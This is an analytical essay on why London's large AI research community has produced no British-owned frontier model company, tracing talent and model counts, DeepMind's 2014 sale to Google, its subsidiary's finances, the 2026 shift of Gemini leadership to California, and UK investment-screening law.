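# Why London's AI research talent has not produced a British frontier model company

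## What it takes to build a foundation model, and what London has

London has one of the largest concentrations of artificial intelligence researchers outside the United States. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, began there, and its London staff still build part of Gemini. But the models belong to Google, an American company. No British-owned company has a general-purpose model comparable to Gemini or to the models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also American.

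Going from a pool of researchers to a company that owns a leading model takes several steps, and most of them require things that researchers do not bring.

### The basic terms

A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. It consists of a very long list of numbers called parameters. In the first and usually most expensive stage of training, a program feeds the model text, and often images, sound and computer code, in small pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then train the model further to follow instructions, use software tools or work through a problem in steps. A law firm, a hospital and a programmer can all use the same model, so its developer can recover the cost of one very expensive training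 run from many customers.

A frontier model is a general-purpose foundation model whose capabilities are at or near the best available at the time. Because the best models keep improving, a laboratory that takes eighteen months to match today's best will have built a good model that is behind the frontier. Staying at the frontier therefore means continually paying for new training runs. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, led the world in its field but was not a frontier model because it was not general-purpose.

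Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, and also the chips and data centres that supply it. It comes in two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total number of them measures the size of a training run. A GPU hour is one AI chip used for one hour, the unit in which suppliers sell compute and governments grant it. A rule of thumb ties the size of a run to the model:

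C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that first went on sale in 2022, can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so the job needs about 4.4 million GPU hours. Ten thousand such chips would finish it in 18 days if nothing went wrong. Frontier runs in 2026 are far larger. Laboratories also use a great deal of compute on experiments before the final run and on serving customers afterwards.

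An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, within the terms of its licence. A young company can adapt such a model for a small fraction of what it cost to develop. But the original developer still decides what goes into the expensive first stage of training and whether to release the next version.

### What a frontier developer needs

A company that wants to train frontier models needs all of the following, and needs them at the same time.

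- Researchers, who choose the model's design, the mix of data and the methods of training. A company without them can only copy what others have published, so it arrives late however many chips it has.
- Engineers who have run large training jobs. With ten thousand chips on one job, hardware failures are routine, and a fault that nobody notices can waste weeks of compute. People learn to manage this mostly by doing it, inside the few companies that have enough chips.
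- Chips. Researchers who lack them cannot test an idea at the scale where it has to work, and tend to leave for an employer who can offer that.
- Electricity. The ten thousand chips in the example draw somewhere between ten and fifteen megawatts with their cooling and networking, and chips that wait two years for a grid connection lose much of their value in the meantime.
- Capital, because the bills for chips, power and salaries arrive before the first sale does.
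- Data. Where the training material is thin, in a language or a profession for instance, the model will usually be weak, and extra compute is a poor substitute.
- Paying customers, whose money covers the next run and whose complaints show the developer where the model fails. A laboratory without them lives on its investors' patience.

These inputs attract one another. Researchers go where the chips are, investors go where the researchers are, and customers prefer a supplier that looks likely to last. A city can therefore be very strong in research talent and still have no frontier company.

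Some of these inputs are easier than others for a British company to get from abroad. A company in London can rent chips in Norway or Texas that run on local electricity, so expensive power in England is a serious obstacle to English data centres but not necessarily to an English model company. The company can also raise money abroad, but investors want shares in return, and if foreigners own enough of them, the company is no longer British. Engineers with experience of the largest training runs are scarce everywhere, and most already have well-paid jobs. A shortage in Britain therefore counts as a cause only if a determined company could not have overcome it by spending money.

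Even a company with all these inputs can fall behind. Google had pledged to spend as much as $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, but in August it was still months behind schedule with the most powerful version of Gemini. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, cites people familiar with the matter who put some of the trouble down to geography. Google had merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian laboratory, in 2023, but the researchers went on working on two continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated staff on both. The sources are anonymous, and their account suits the reorganisation that Google was then carrying out. Still, it is plausible that a company also needs someone who can commit its people, chips and money to a single plan.

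### The London cluster

London has had the researchers longer than anything else on the list. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, set up the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London (UCL) in 1998 to study learning in both brains and machines. Imperial College London trains many computer scientists and engineers, and Oxford and Cambridge are each about an hour away by train. DeepMind came directly out of this setting. Demis Hassabis took a first degree at Cambridge and a doctorate at UCL, met the machine-learning researcher Shane Legg at the Gatsby Unit, and founded the company in 2010 with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.

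Hassabis admits that patriotism played some part in his choice of London over California for DeepMind, but he told an audience in the spring of 2026 that the main reason was the supply of people. Britain had "incredible talent" that American employers were overlooking, and he expected to have it to himself for four or five years, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*. That advantage could last only until other employers noticed the talent too. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Hassabis credits the success of DeepMind and a few other companies with showing American investors and technology firms what London had to offer. Many of those firms now have their European head offices in the city, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened offices there from 2023 onwards.

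Hassabis is not neutral about London, where he has spent twelve years running an American company's laboratory. His phrase "a big base here and thousands of researchers" is also too vague to use as a count, since it may include DeepMind staff elsewhere. Google's spending on property is firmer evidence that the company plans to stay. It arrived in King's Cross in 2016 and announced a plan to buy 6 Pancras Square in November 2026 (Alessi, *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross*, Google blog, 2026). The building is Google's longstanding UK headquarters, and the sellers are an arm of the French bank BNP Paribas and a Canadian public-sector pension investor (*Google agrees purchase of King's Cross headquarters*, Business Quarter, 2026).

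The cluster has also begun to produce large new companies. David Silver, one of DeepMind's best-known researchers, left its London office in 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in seed (first-stage) funding. Simon Bouton, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years and oversaw its operational staff, was planning in August to join CuspAI, another London start-up, The Straits Times reported. The size of Silver's seed round suggests that investors will back a London laboratory, at least when someone of his reputation runs it. It is still unclear whether Ineffable Intelligence will build a general-purpose model, or who will own the company by then.

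### Where the work is done, who owns the company and who controls the machines

People who describe an AI company as a "London laboratory" often conflate where its staff work, who owns it, and who controls the computers that train and run its models. People in London, Mountain View and elsewhere work on Gemini, but Alphabet owns the company that develops it, and Google controls the computers and designs its own AI chips for training.

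Events in the summer of 2026 showed how little the first fact determines the others. Google announced that Hassabis would step back from running DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had spent 13 years at DeepMind and had moved to Mountain View within the previous year, took over the laboratory and Gemini. He reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important part of Google's work on AI coding, also moved from Britain to California.

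Google says Hassabis chose to return to science. Constantin also gives a less comfortable account, in which control of the laboratory had been in dispute for some time. Whatever the motive, Alphabet still owned DeepMind after the change, Hassabis stayed in London, and Google went on to buy the building. Yet because of an internal appointment, the person who directs Gemini from day to day is now based more than five thousand miles from King's Cross. This is a good reason to define a company as domestic, or British-owned, only if its controlling ownership is in the UK and its top decisions are made there. A foreign company meets neither condition, however many staff it has in London.

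A company can have British shareholders and a London office without controlling the machines it uses. It might rent all its chips from an American cloud provider, which could raise the price, ration capacity or let the contract lapse. An American company can also build a data centre in the north of England and use it to serve customers anywhere in the world. Britain then gets the construction jobs and some tax, but a British laboratory has no better claim to the machines than anyone else.

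Which of these matters most depends on what a government wants. Skilled jobs are created where the work is done, while profits go mostly to the owners. To keep using AI if a foreign supplier withdraws, a country needs a copy of the model's parameters and computers to run it on. This last concern is close to what many people mean by AI sovereignty, a disputed term. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, describes the aim as preserving the country's ability to make strategic choices about how AI develops and how people use it domestically.

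### Who makes policy

In Britain those choices passed to a new government in July 2026, when Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister on the 20th (Global Government Forum, *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’*, 2026). Within days he broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had created in 2023 and which had been responsible for AI. According to the official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, now holds AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Science, innovation and support for growing firms went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister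 for AI, works jointly in the Cabinet Office and BIST and attends Cabinet (*Ministerial Appointments*, 2026). He also leads a new AI Taskforce, chaired by Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). The Treasury still decides how much there is to spend, and in October it promised another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, the state programme that invests in British AI companies (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Dunlop's comment for the Institute for Government, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, calls the break-up a mistake, partly because the AI minister used to have the support of one department and now has responsibilities in two, neither of which runs the government's digital service. A company that wants compute, investment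 and a public contract will probably also have to deal with more departments.

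## How large the gap is

The United States has between six and eight times as many AI researchers as Britain, according to the two best recent counts. In 2025 it released 50 notable AI models, while Britain released one. Both comparisons depend on which researchers and models are counted, and the model comparison depends heavily on which country gets the credit for Gemini.

### Researchers

One count of researchers, by The Economist, records where the first author of each study presented at NeurIPS was working. NeurIPS is among the largest machine-learning conferences, and the first author is usually the person who did most of the work. For 2025 The Economist found 2,152 first authors in China, 1,810 in the United States, 244 in South Korea, 230 in the UK, 140 in Canada and 103 in France, according to a chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. In 2016 the UK ranked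 second, behind the United States.

This method counts each paper once, for a single country. But the first author is often a doctoral student, while the senior researcher who runs the project tends to be listed last. The alternative gives every institution a full count for each paper it appears on, so a paper by one person at UCL and another at Stanford counts once for each. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes a widely shared chart that used this method for one conference. The chart's compiler, Lopushanskyy, found that Europe, including Britain and Switzerland, accounted for less than 10% of the papers.

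Neither method counts unpublished work, which matters more for London than for most places. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in 2025 DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Conference counts therefore probably understate how much research DeepMind's London staff do.

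The British company Zeki Data counts much more broadly. It looks for people who have left a public trace of AI work, such as a paper, a dataset or a new model. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses Zeki's figures for what it calls AI authors and inventors. In 2025 there were 220,520 in the United States, 34,370 in the UK, 31,450 in Canada and 18,820 in France. Zeki's count leaves out China.

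About 51% of the British group have doctorates, the highest share of any country in the data, compared with 42% in the United States, 41% in France and 37% in Canada. Multiplying those shares by the number of authors and inventors per head gives about 25 people with doctorates per 100,000 inhabitants in Britain, 27 in the United States, 28 in Canada and 11 in France. Britain therefore has almost as many highly trained AI people for its size as the United States. However, the doctorates may be in any subject, and the figures do not show how many new AI PhDs British universities award each year.

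Counts of AI researchers from different studies can't be compared directly. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reports a study by the research-data company Digital Science that put the number of AI researchers in China at 30,000. Zeki's figure for Britain is higher, but Britain cannot plausibly have more AI researchers than China, so Digital Science must have used a far narrower definition of a researcher. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that, by this definition, China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

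Citations are a rough measure of quality. British institutions contributed to nine of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, compared with 46 for the United States, 41 for China and five for Canada. France was outside the top ten countries. Stanford HAI counts a paper more than once if its authors are in several countries. The American lead over Britain is about five to one, slightly smaller than in the headcounts, but nine papers are too few for a firm conclusion.

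None of these counts separates London from the rest of the country. AI World sorted every paper accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 by its authors' institutions and named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three hubs that increasingly shape the field. London may still have one of the largest concentrations of AI researchers outside the United States, but at least two Chinese cities appear to be ahead of it. Office leases are a poor substitute for a headcount because companies rent space before they hire. Anthropic, for example, recently took London space for 800 people, roughly four times its staff there, according to The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London*.

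### Models

Most national comparisons of models rely on a single database from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it meets any one of several criteria, such as having more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, or the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark. A model can also qualify if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Epoch AI's staff can add other models at their discretion.

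Stanford HAI's February 2026 snapshot of the database contained 95 notable models from 2025, of which 50 were American, 30 Chinese and five South Korean. The UK, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each.

| Country | First authors at NeurIPS, 2025 | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,810 | 220,520 | 46 | 50 |
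| China | 2,152 | not counted | 41 | 30 |
| South Korea | 244 | 5,960 | outside top ten | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 230 | 34,370 | 9 | 1 |
| Canada | 140 | 31,450 | 5 | 1 |
| France | 103 | 18,820 | outside top ten | 1 |

If Britain had produced notable models at the American rate per first author, it would have had about six in 2025, or about eight at the American rate per author and inventor. France and Canada also fell short, by two or three models each on the first-author measure, so the shortfall is not peculiar to Britain. South Korea was an exception, releasing five notable models with about as many first authors as Britain and, by Zeki's count, about a sixth as many AI authors and inventors. LG AI Research, the laboratory of a large industrial group, had a part in four of them. A country evidently does not need a bigger research base than Britain's to produce several such models in a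 year, though one year's figures cannot show what made the difference.

The British total may well rise, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models and the revisions can be large. The previous edition of the AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States, 15 from China and three from France for 2024 (Bett, 2025, *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024*). The new edition reports that American releases fell to 50 in 2025, which can be true only if the American figure for 2024 has since grown by more than ten. Epoch AI also warns that less prominent models can take months to enter the database and that its coverage of specialised fields such as audio generation is probably worse. It might therefore miss a small British company with a specialised product.

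A frontier model is much less likely to be missing, because training on that scale is hard to overlook. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Six came from Google DeepMind, including Gemini 1.0 Ultra at about 5 × 10²⁵, and two came from the French company Mistral, the larger at about 2.1 × 10²⁵. None came from a British-owned developer. Many of the figures are inferred from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known training compute. The 10²⁵ threshold is also low by now. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

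Capability scores show a similar gap. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Gemini 3 Pro led at the end of 2025 with 154, and Epoch AI lists its developer under both the UK and the United States. The best model listed under the UK alone was Stable Beluga 2, which scored 117. The London company Stability AI made it by further training Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and released it in July 2023. France's best model, Mistral Medium 3, scored 135. The index covers only models with enough test results, so it may omit newer British models.

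### Which country made Gemini?

Counts of models by country depend on how the counter assigns each model a nationality. A Gemini model built by teams in London and California is both British and American if the counter goes by where its authors work. It is also both if the counter goes by where the developer is based and treats Google DeepMind as based in both countries. It is American if the counter goes by ownership or, since Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini, by where the person in charge works.

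Epoch AI assigns models to countries by the developer's location. It lists Gopher and Chinchilla, language models that DeepMind published in 2021 and 2022, under the UK alone, although Google had owned DeepMind for years by then. It lists the Gemini models, which came after DeepMind merged with Google Brain, under both the UK and the US.

Sources differ in how they count a model attributed to more than one country. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* gives each country full credit, so the national totals can add up to more than the number of models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* divides the model's training compute equally between its countries. Epoch AI's chart of large-scale models leaves such models out of the national totals and puts them in a "Multinational" category.

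The AI Index figures for 2025 show how much this matters. Stanford HAI states that a model belongs to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there. Taken literally, this rule should make many of Google's models British as well as American. Yet Google had 12 notable models in 2025, including DeepMind's, and the UK had only one, so the compilers must have treated nearly all of Google's models as American only. If London staff worked on all 12, the published figures assign them all to the United States, and Britain's single model came from another developer, the totals would be as follows.

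| Rule for Google's 12 models | United States | China | South Korea | UK | UK's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American only, by ownership | 50 | 30 | 5 | 1 | joint fourth |
| Full credit to both countries | 50 | 30 | 5 | 13 | third |
| Half to each country | 44 | 30 | 5 | 7 | third |
| Separate multinational category | 38 | 30 | 5 | 1 | joint fourth |

If Britain got full credit for each Google model London was involved in, five of the 12 would put it ahead of South Korea. With half credit, it would need nine. Even full credit for all 12 would leave Britain with about a quarter of the American total and far behind China.

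The same thing happens with large-scale models, which Epoch AI defines as those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5,000 times that much. Epoch AI's text credits the UK with 42 large-scale models and the European Union with 45. But in the data behind its chart, which cover 453 models up to September 2025, the UK's own layer has only about nine. Most of the other 33 are presumably Google DeepMind's. An earlier version, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), credited the UK with six. Over the following year, the number of models in the database roughly doubled, while the British total rose sevenfold. A change in how Epoch AI labelled Google DeepMind would explain that better than a sudden increase in British model-building.

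Dividing training compute between countries also leaves the size of the gap uncertain. Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, even though his method would give Britain half the compute of any model labelled both British and American. But he can include only models with a numerical estimate, and Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had none for Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so his figures may leave out the compute that would raise Britain's share most.

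Full or half credit for Google's 12 models is reasonable when judging the work of London's researchers, who helped build them. Ownership is a better test of whether Britain has a frontier model company, and by that test none of the 12 counts as British.

### Hassabis's former lieutenants

In the summer of 2026, the Financial Times reported that none of Demis Hassabis's former lieutenants was building a homegrown British frontier model. Tim Bradshaw wrote in the paper that many people credit London's thriving AI scene to Hassabis's resistance to moving DeepMind to America, as UK20's *The new Square Mile* relates.

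The finding covers only senior people who have left DeepMind, so it leaves out more junior alumni and founders who never worked there. It also leaves out London companies that make specialised models, some of which may lead their fields, and former DeepMind staff who train general-purpose models for foreign owners.

David Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the hardest case to classify. Silver spent nearly 13 years at DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company wants to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Those systems relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. By September,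 Wojciech Czarnecki and Lasse Espeholt, both formerly of DeepMind, had joined Silver as cofounders. Silver is clearly building a frontier model if the term covers any attempt at the most capable general system, but not if it has to be a language model like Gemini.

The newspaper's statement is accurate about what British companies had produced by that summer, but less accurate about what they were attempting. Silver's company could make it out of date.

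### Experience of large training runs

These counts are worst at capturing the skill a new frontier company needs most, keeping a large training run going, because that work may not produce a paper, a patent or a citation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose the training code, model size or training time of several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI. An engineer can therefore have rare and valuable experience and barely appear in public data.

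Zeki has tried to get a closer estimate by looking at employers. Nolan reports that it used public information from August 2026 to identify 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. That is about one person for every 25 AI authors and inventors in the 21 countries for which Stanford HAI gives figures, although the two groups need not overlap. The total is worldwide, with no separate figure for London. Zeki says it may have missed people, and it excluded managers and executives, some of whom will have directed the largest training runs. Many of the 20,900 will never have had a central part in training a frontier model. Nolan describes the group with the experience to train and improve such models as relatively small.

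The number of them who live in London is unknown. Most of those who do probably gained their experience at Google DeepMind, because no British-owned company has trained a model large enough to appear on Epoch AI's list.

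## The sale of DeepMind to Google and what followed

DeepMind was just over three years old when Google bought it in January 2014. It had no product on sale, and its best-known investors were foreign.

### Foreign money from the start

In 2010 DeepMind's founders wanted investors who would fund years of research into general-purpose AI with no date for a product, and they found them in California. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, backed the company through his firm Founders Fund, though he would have preferred it to move to Silicon Valley. Elon Musk invested too, as did Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, and Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. By the time of the sale DeepMind had reportedly raised about $50 million.

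Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, then fought a bidding war for DeepMind, according to *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, The Spectator's review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*. Google won with $650 million, of which Hassabis received $136 million. Newspapers at the time gave the price as £400 million, which was nearly the same at that day's exchange rate. DeepMind's researchers had published a program in December 2013 that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen, so the reviewer is a little unfair to think the company had done nothing of note before the sale. Still, Google was certainly paying for the researchers and their potential.

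According to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's biography, Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg could not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Mallaby apparently offers little explanation of why Hassabis also rejected Musk. All the bidders ran American companies, so the choice between them did not affect whether DeepMind stayed British.

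The sale drew little attention in Westminster. According to Davies's *A Lost Decade*, an essay on British AI policy published by the AI Now Institute, the government made no formal statement, and DeepMind came up in Parliament only once that year, in a House of Lords debate on research spending several months after the sale.

### What Google supplied

Davies notes that DeepMind cited access to compute as one of its reasons for selling. Google had the data centres and was designing its own AI chips. AlphaGo ran on those chips in 2016, when no outside customer could buy or rent them.

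Google also tolerated DeepMind's losses. DeepMind lost $649 million in 2019, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. That is almost exactly what Google had paid for the company five years earlier, and about thirteen times what DeepMind had raised before the sale. Staff cost £473 million that year. The same accounts record that another Alphabet company waived about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. An independent DeepMind would have spent less, because it would not have paid its researchers on Google's scale. Even so, it is hard to think of a British investor of the 2010s who would have covered several such years in a row for a company with no customers. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* credits Google's cash with letting the scientists pursue open-ended research without worrying much about revenue.

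The Bennett School (2025), a public-policy school at Cambridge, treats the sale as an example of "the DeepMind pattern", in which a country produces excellent research but lacks the infrastructure to build a large company on it, so the researchers look for a foreign buyer. This leaves Britain with influence over the technology but no control over it. The pattern fits DeepMind's need for compute well but fits the bidding war less well, because the founders had a choice of rich backers and picked the one whose view of AI they shared.

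### Trying to get out

Page and Brin held that view, but they did not stay in charge. Page handed Google to Sundar Pichai in 2015 and stepped down as Alphabet's CEO in 2019. The LessWrong reviewer concludes from Mallaby's book that the founders understood where AI was going better than Pichai did, but were not active enough in the company to offset his focus on the nearer term.

Hassabis and Suleyman tried to take DeepMind out of Google. Axios, citing Mallaby's account, reports that they persuaded Reid Hoffman, the American co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards a spin-out, and that their lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. Google refused, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the company had also ended talks about a looser arrangement that would have given DeepMind a legal structure closer to a charity's.

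The founders had little to bargain with. Google owned all the shares, and Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered DeepMind's losses for only about eighteen months at the 2019 rate, or less if Google had stopped buying its research. A spun-out DeepMind would have needed another large investor almost immediately, probably an American one. The plan might have produced an independent laboratory in London, but not necessarily a British-owned one.

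In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain under Hassabis, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had alarmed Google's managers. Although the merger put the Californian laboratory under a Londoner on paper, it made DeepMind responsible for Google's most important product, and a parent company is unlikely to give such a unit much independence.

### How London and California divide the business

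The accounts of DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British subsidiary, give the clearest view of where the money comes from.

| Year | Turnover | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £265.5 million | loss of about £477 million |
| 2020 | £826.2 million | profit of £43.8 million |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | profit of £113 million |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | profit of £174 million |

DeepMind moved into profit in 2020 on payments from other Alphabet companies, not sales to outside customers. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 attributes all of the turnover to research and development for those companies. Alphabet is on both sides of the transaction and can set the price, and ITPro mentions suspicions of creative accounting over the 2020 jump. Turnover exceeded administrative expenses by about 10% in 2023 and 19% in 2024, which is consistent with Alphabet paying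 DeepMind's costs plus a margin. DeepMind can also return the profit to its parent. Its *Directors' Report* (2024), which covers 2023, records a dividend of £175 million, more than that year's profit.

The DeepMind subsidiary has no direct employees. Other Alphabet companies employ its workforce, and Google LLC has promised in writing to support it financially. Its two directors in 2024 were Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, so Hassabis was not on its board. The subsidiary also does not seem to run any large computers. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, including heating, an average of about 0.84 megawatts. A cluster of ten thousand H100 chips would draw more than ten times as much. The directors stated that the merger with Google Brain had not affected the company's operations, which is believable because such a company makes very few decisions.

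It is less clear who legally owns the patents and model parameters. When one company in a group pays another for research, the payer usually takes the rights, and none of DeepMind's turnover came from licences or products. Legal ownership matters less here than it would between unrelated companies, since Alphabet could move the rights between its subsidiaries at will.

Decisions about products have been moving to California, though Google disputes this. When Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory in August 2026, he did not inherit Hassabis's title of chief executive. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said the change shifted power to Mountain View and reduced the laboratory's independence. One of them said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson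 replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research, and that much of its leadership would remain in London. The engineers spoke anonymously at an unhappy time, and the spokesperson had staff to reassure. Both accounts may be right if London keeps considerable freedom in research while California decides what Google releases and when.

Military work is a better test of who decides, because staff in London openly objected to it. DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained a promise in 2014 that Google would not use their technology for military purposes. In February 2025 Google dropped a public commitment not to build AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider, and that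 a group in London began a campaign for union recognition. The contract still stands, so whatever promise the founders obtained did not give London a veto.

### Did DeepMind crowd out a British rival?

The AI researcher Ross Taylor argued in June 2026 that DeepMind had crowded out a British competitor because ministers treated it as the national champion. This could happen without anyone at Google behaving badly, since a minister who believes that Britain already has a world-class AI company has little reason to spend money or political effort on creating another. Officials turn to the existing company for advice, and investors notice which company the government favours. DeepMind can also pay salaries that a start-up cannot. ITPro reported that many of its researchers were earning £1 million or more a year.

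Ministers have relied on DeepMind as evidence of Britain's strength in AI. British governments have often claimed that the country ranks third in the world, and Davies cites an estimate that its share of citations to the top 100 recent AI papers falls from 7.2% to 1.9% without DeepMind. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) commits the technology department and the company to work together on the government's AI plan, and praises "Google DeepMind's leadership in AI for Science". Ministers sign agreements with other American AI companies too, but DeepMind's London origins make it easier to present as a British success.

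Taylor's argument does not fit the early years well. Ministers, who made no statement about the sale in 2014, were not yet treating DeepMind as a national champion, and they had no programme for British AI laboratories from which it could have displaced others. Davies describes 2010 to 2016 as a period of cuts to public investment, when state support for technology consisted mainly of tax reliefs. If DeepMind crowded anyone out of government favour, it must have done so later.

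Defenders of the sale can point out that Google funded a large laboratory in London for more than a decade, through years of losses, and that the laboratory trained people, including Silver, who have since founded their own companies. The turnover figures overstate how much of Google's money reached London because they include charges between Alphabet companies. The 2019 staff bill of £473 million is a better guide, and it was larger than the purchase price. Without Google, some of the researchers would have started British companies, but others would have gone to California, and many of those from abroad might never have come to London.

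The citation figures fit both accounts equally well. Britain's share would collapse without DeepMind whether the company had absorbed researchers who would otherwise have built British laboratories or had brought in or kept researchers whom Britain would otherwise have lost.

Researchers could learn more by tracing where DeepMind's London staff worked or studied before they joined, and what other offers they had. A laboratory staffed mostly from British universities and start-ups would support Taylor, while one that recruited heavily from abroad would support the defenders. It would also help to know who founds companies as DeepMind's hold on London weakens. Both accounts predict that former DeepMind staff will start some, but only crowding out predicts new laboratories led by people who never worked there and who previously could not hire or raise money.

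The claim about ministers is best tested against government papers from 2023. In April that year the government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models and spoke of building sovereign capability. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which tests models built by companies. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, an investor who had asked in a 2018 essay whether the government should have blocked the sale of DeepMind, or should even buy it back. Taylor has no document showing that officials advised against funding a British model because DeepMind already existed. Officials may equally have thought that £100 million was too little, or that safety was more urgent. There is much better evidence that Google's money built up the London cluster. Taylor's explanation is plausible for the years since about 2021 but unproven.

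### What ministers could have done, and could do now

In 2014 ministers had almost no power to stop the sale. Under the Enterprise Act 2002 they could intervene in a merger on grounds of national security, but ordinarily only if the target had a British turnover above £70 million or the merger gave the companies a combined share of at least a quarter of a market. DeepMind had hardly any turnover and sold nothing that Google also sold.

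The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, removed both thresholds. It works in stages:

1. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that works in any of 17 sensitive areas, one of which is AI. It must do so again before passing 50% and on reaching 75%. A deal that skips this step is legally void.
2. Officials have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment. They can also call in deals that nobody had to notify, including purchases of assets such as patents, generally for up to five years afterwards.
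3. The assessment takes another 30 working days, which the government can extend by 45, and by more if the buyer agrees.
4. Ministers then clear the deal, attach conditions, block it or, if it has already gone through, order the buyer to undo it.

The Act would have given ministers a way to examine the DeepMind sale, but they would probably have approved it. For AI, the 2021 regulations make notification compulsory only if a company uses it to identify or track objects, people or events, or for advanced robotics or cyber security. Lawyers could have argued about whether a program that played Atari games qualified. Ministers could have called the deal in anyway, but they would then have had to find a risk to national security, because the Act does not let them block a sale merely to keep a company British. Google was based in the United States, Britain's closest ally, and few people in 2014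 thought of DeepMind's research as a security matter. At most, a far-sighted minister could have hoped to impose conditions, perhaps on where the research took place or who had access to it.

The Act also cannot be used to reverse the sale, which Hogarth asked about, because it does not cover deals completed before 12 November 2020. It does not cover the changes of August 2026 either, because Google acquired nothing when it put an executive in California in charge of a laboratory it already owned.

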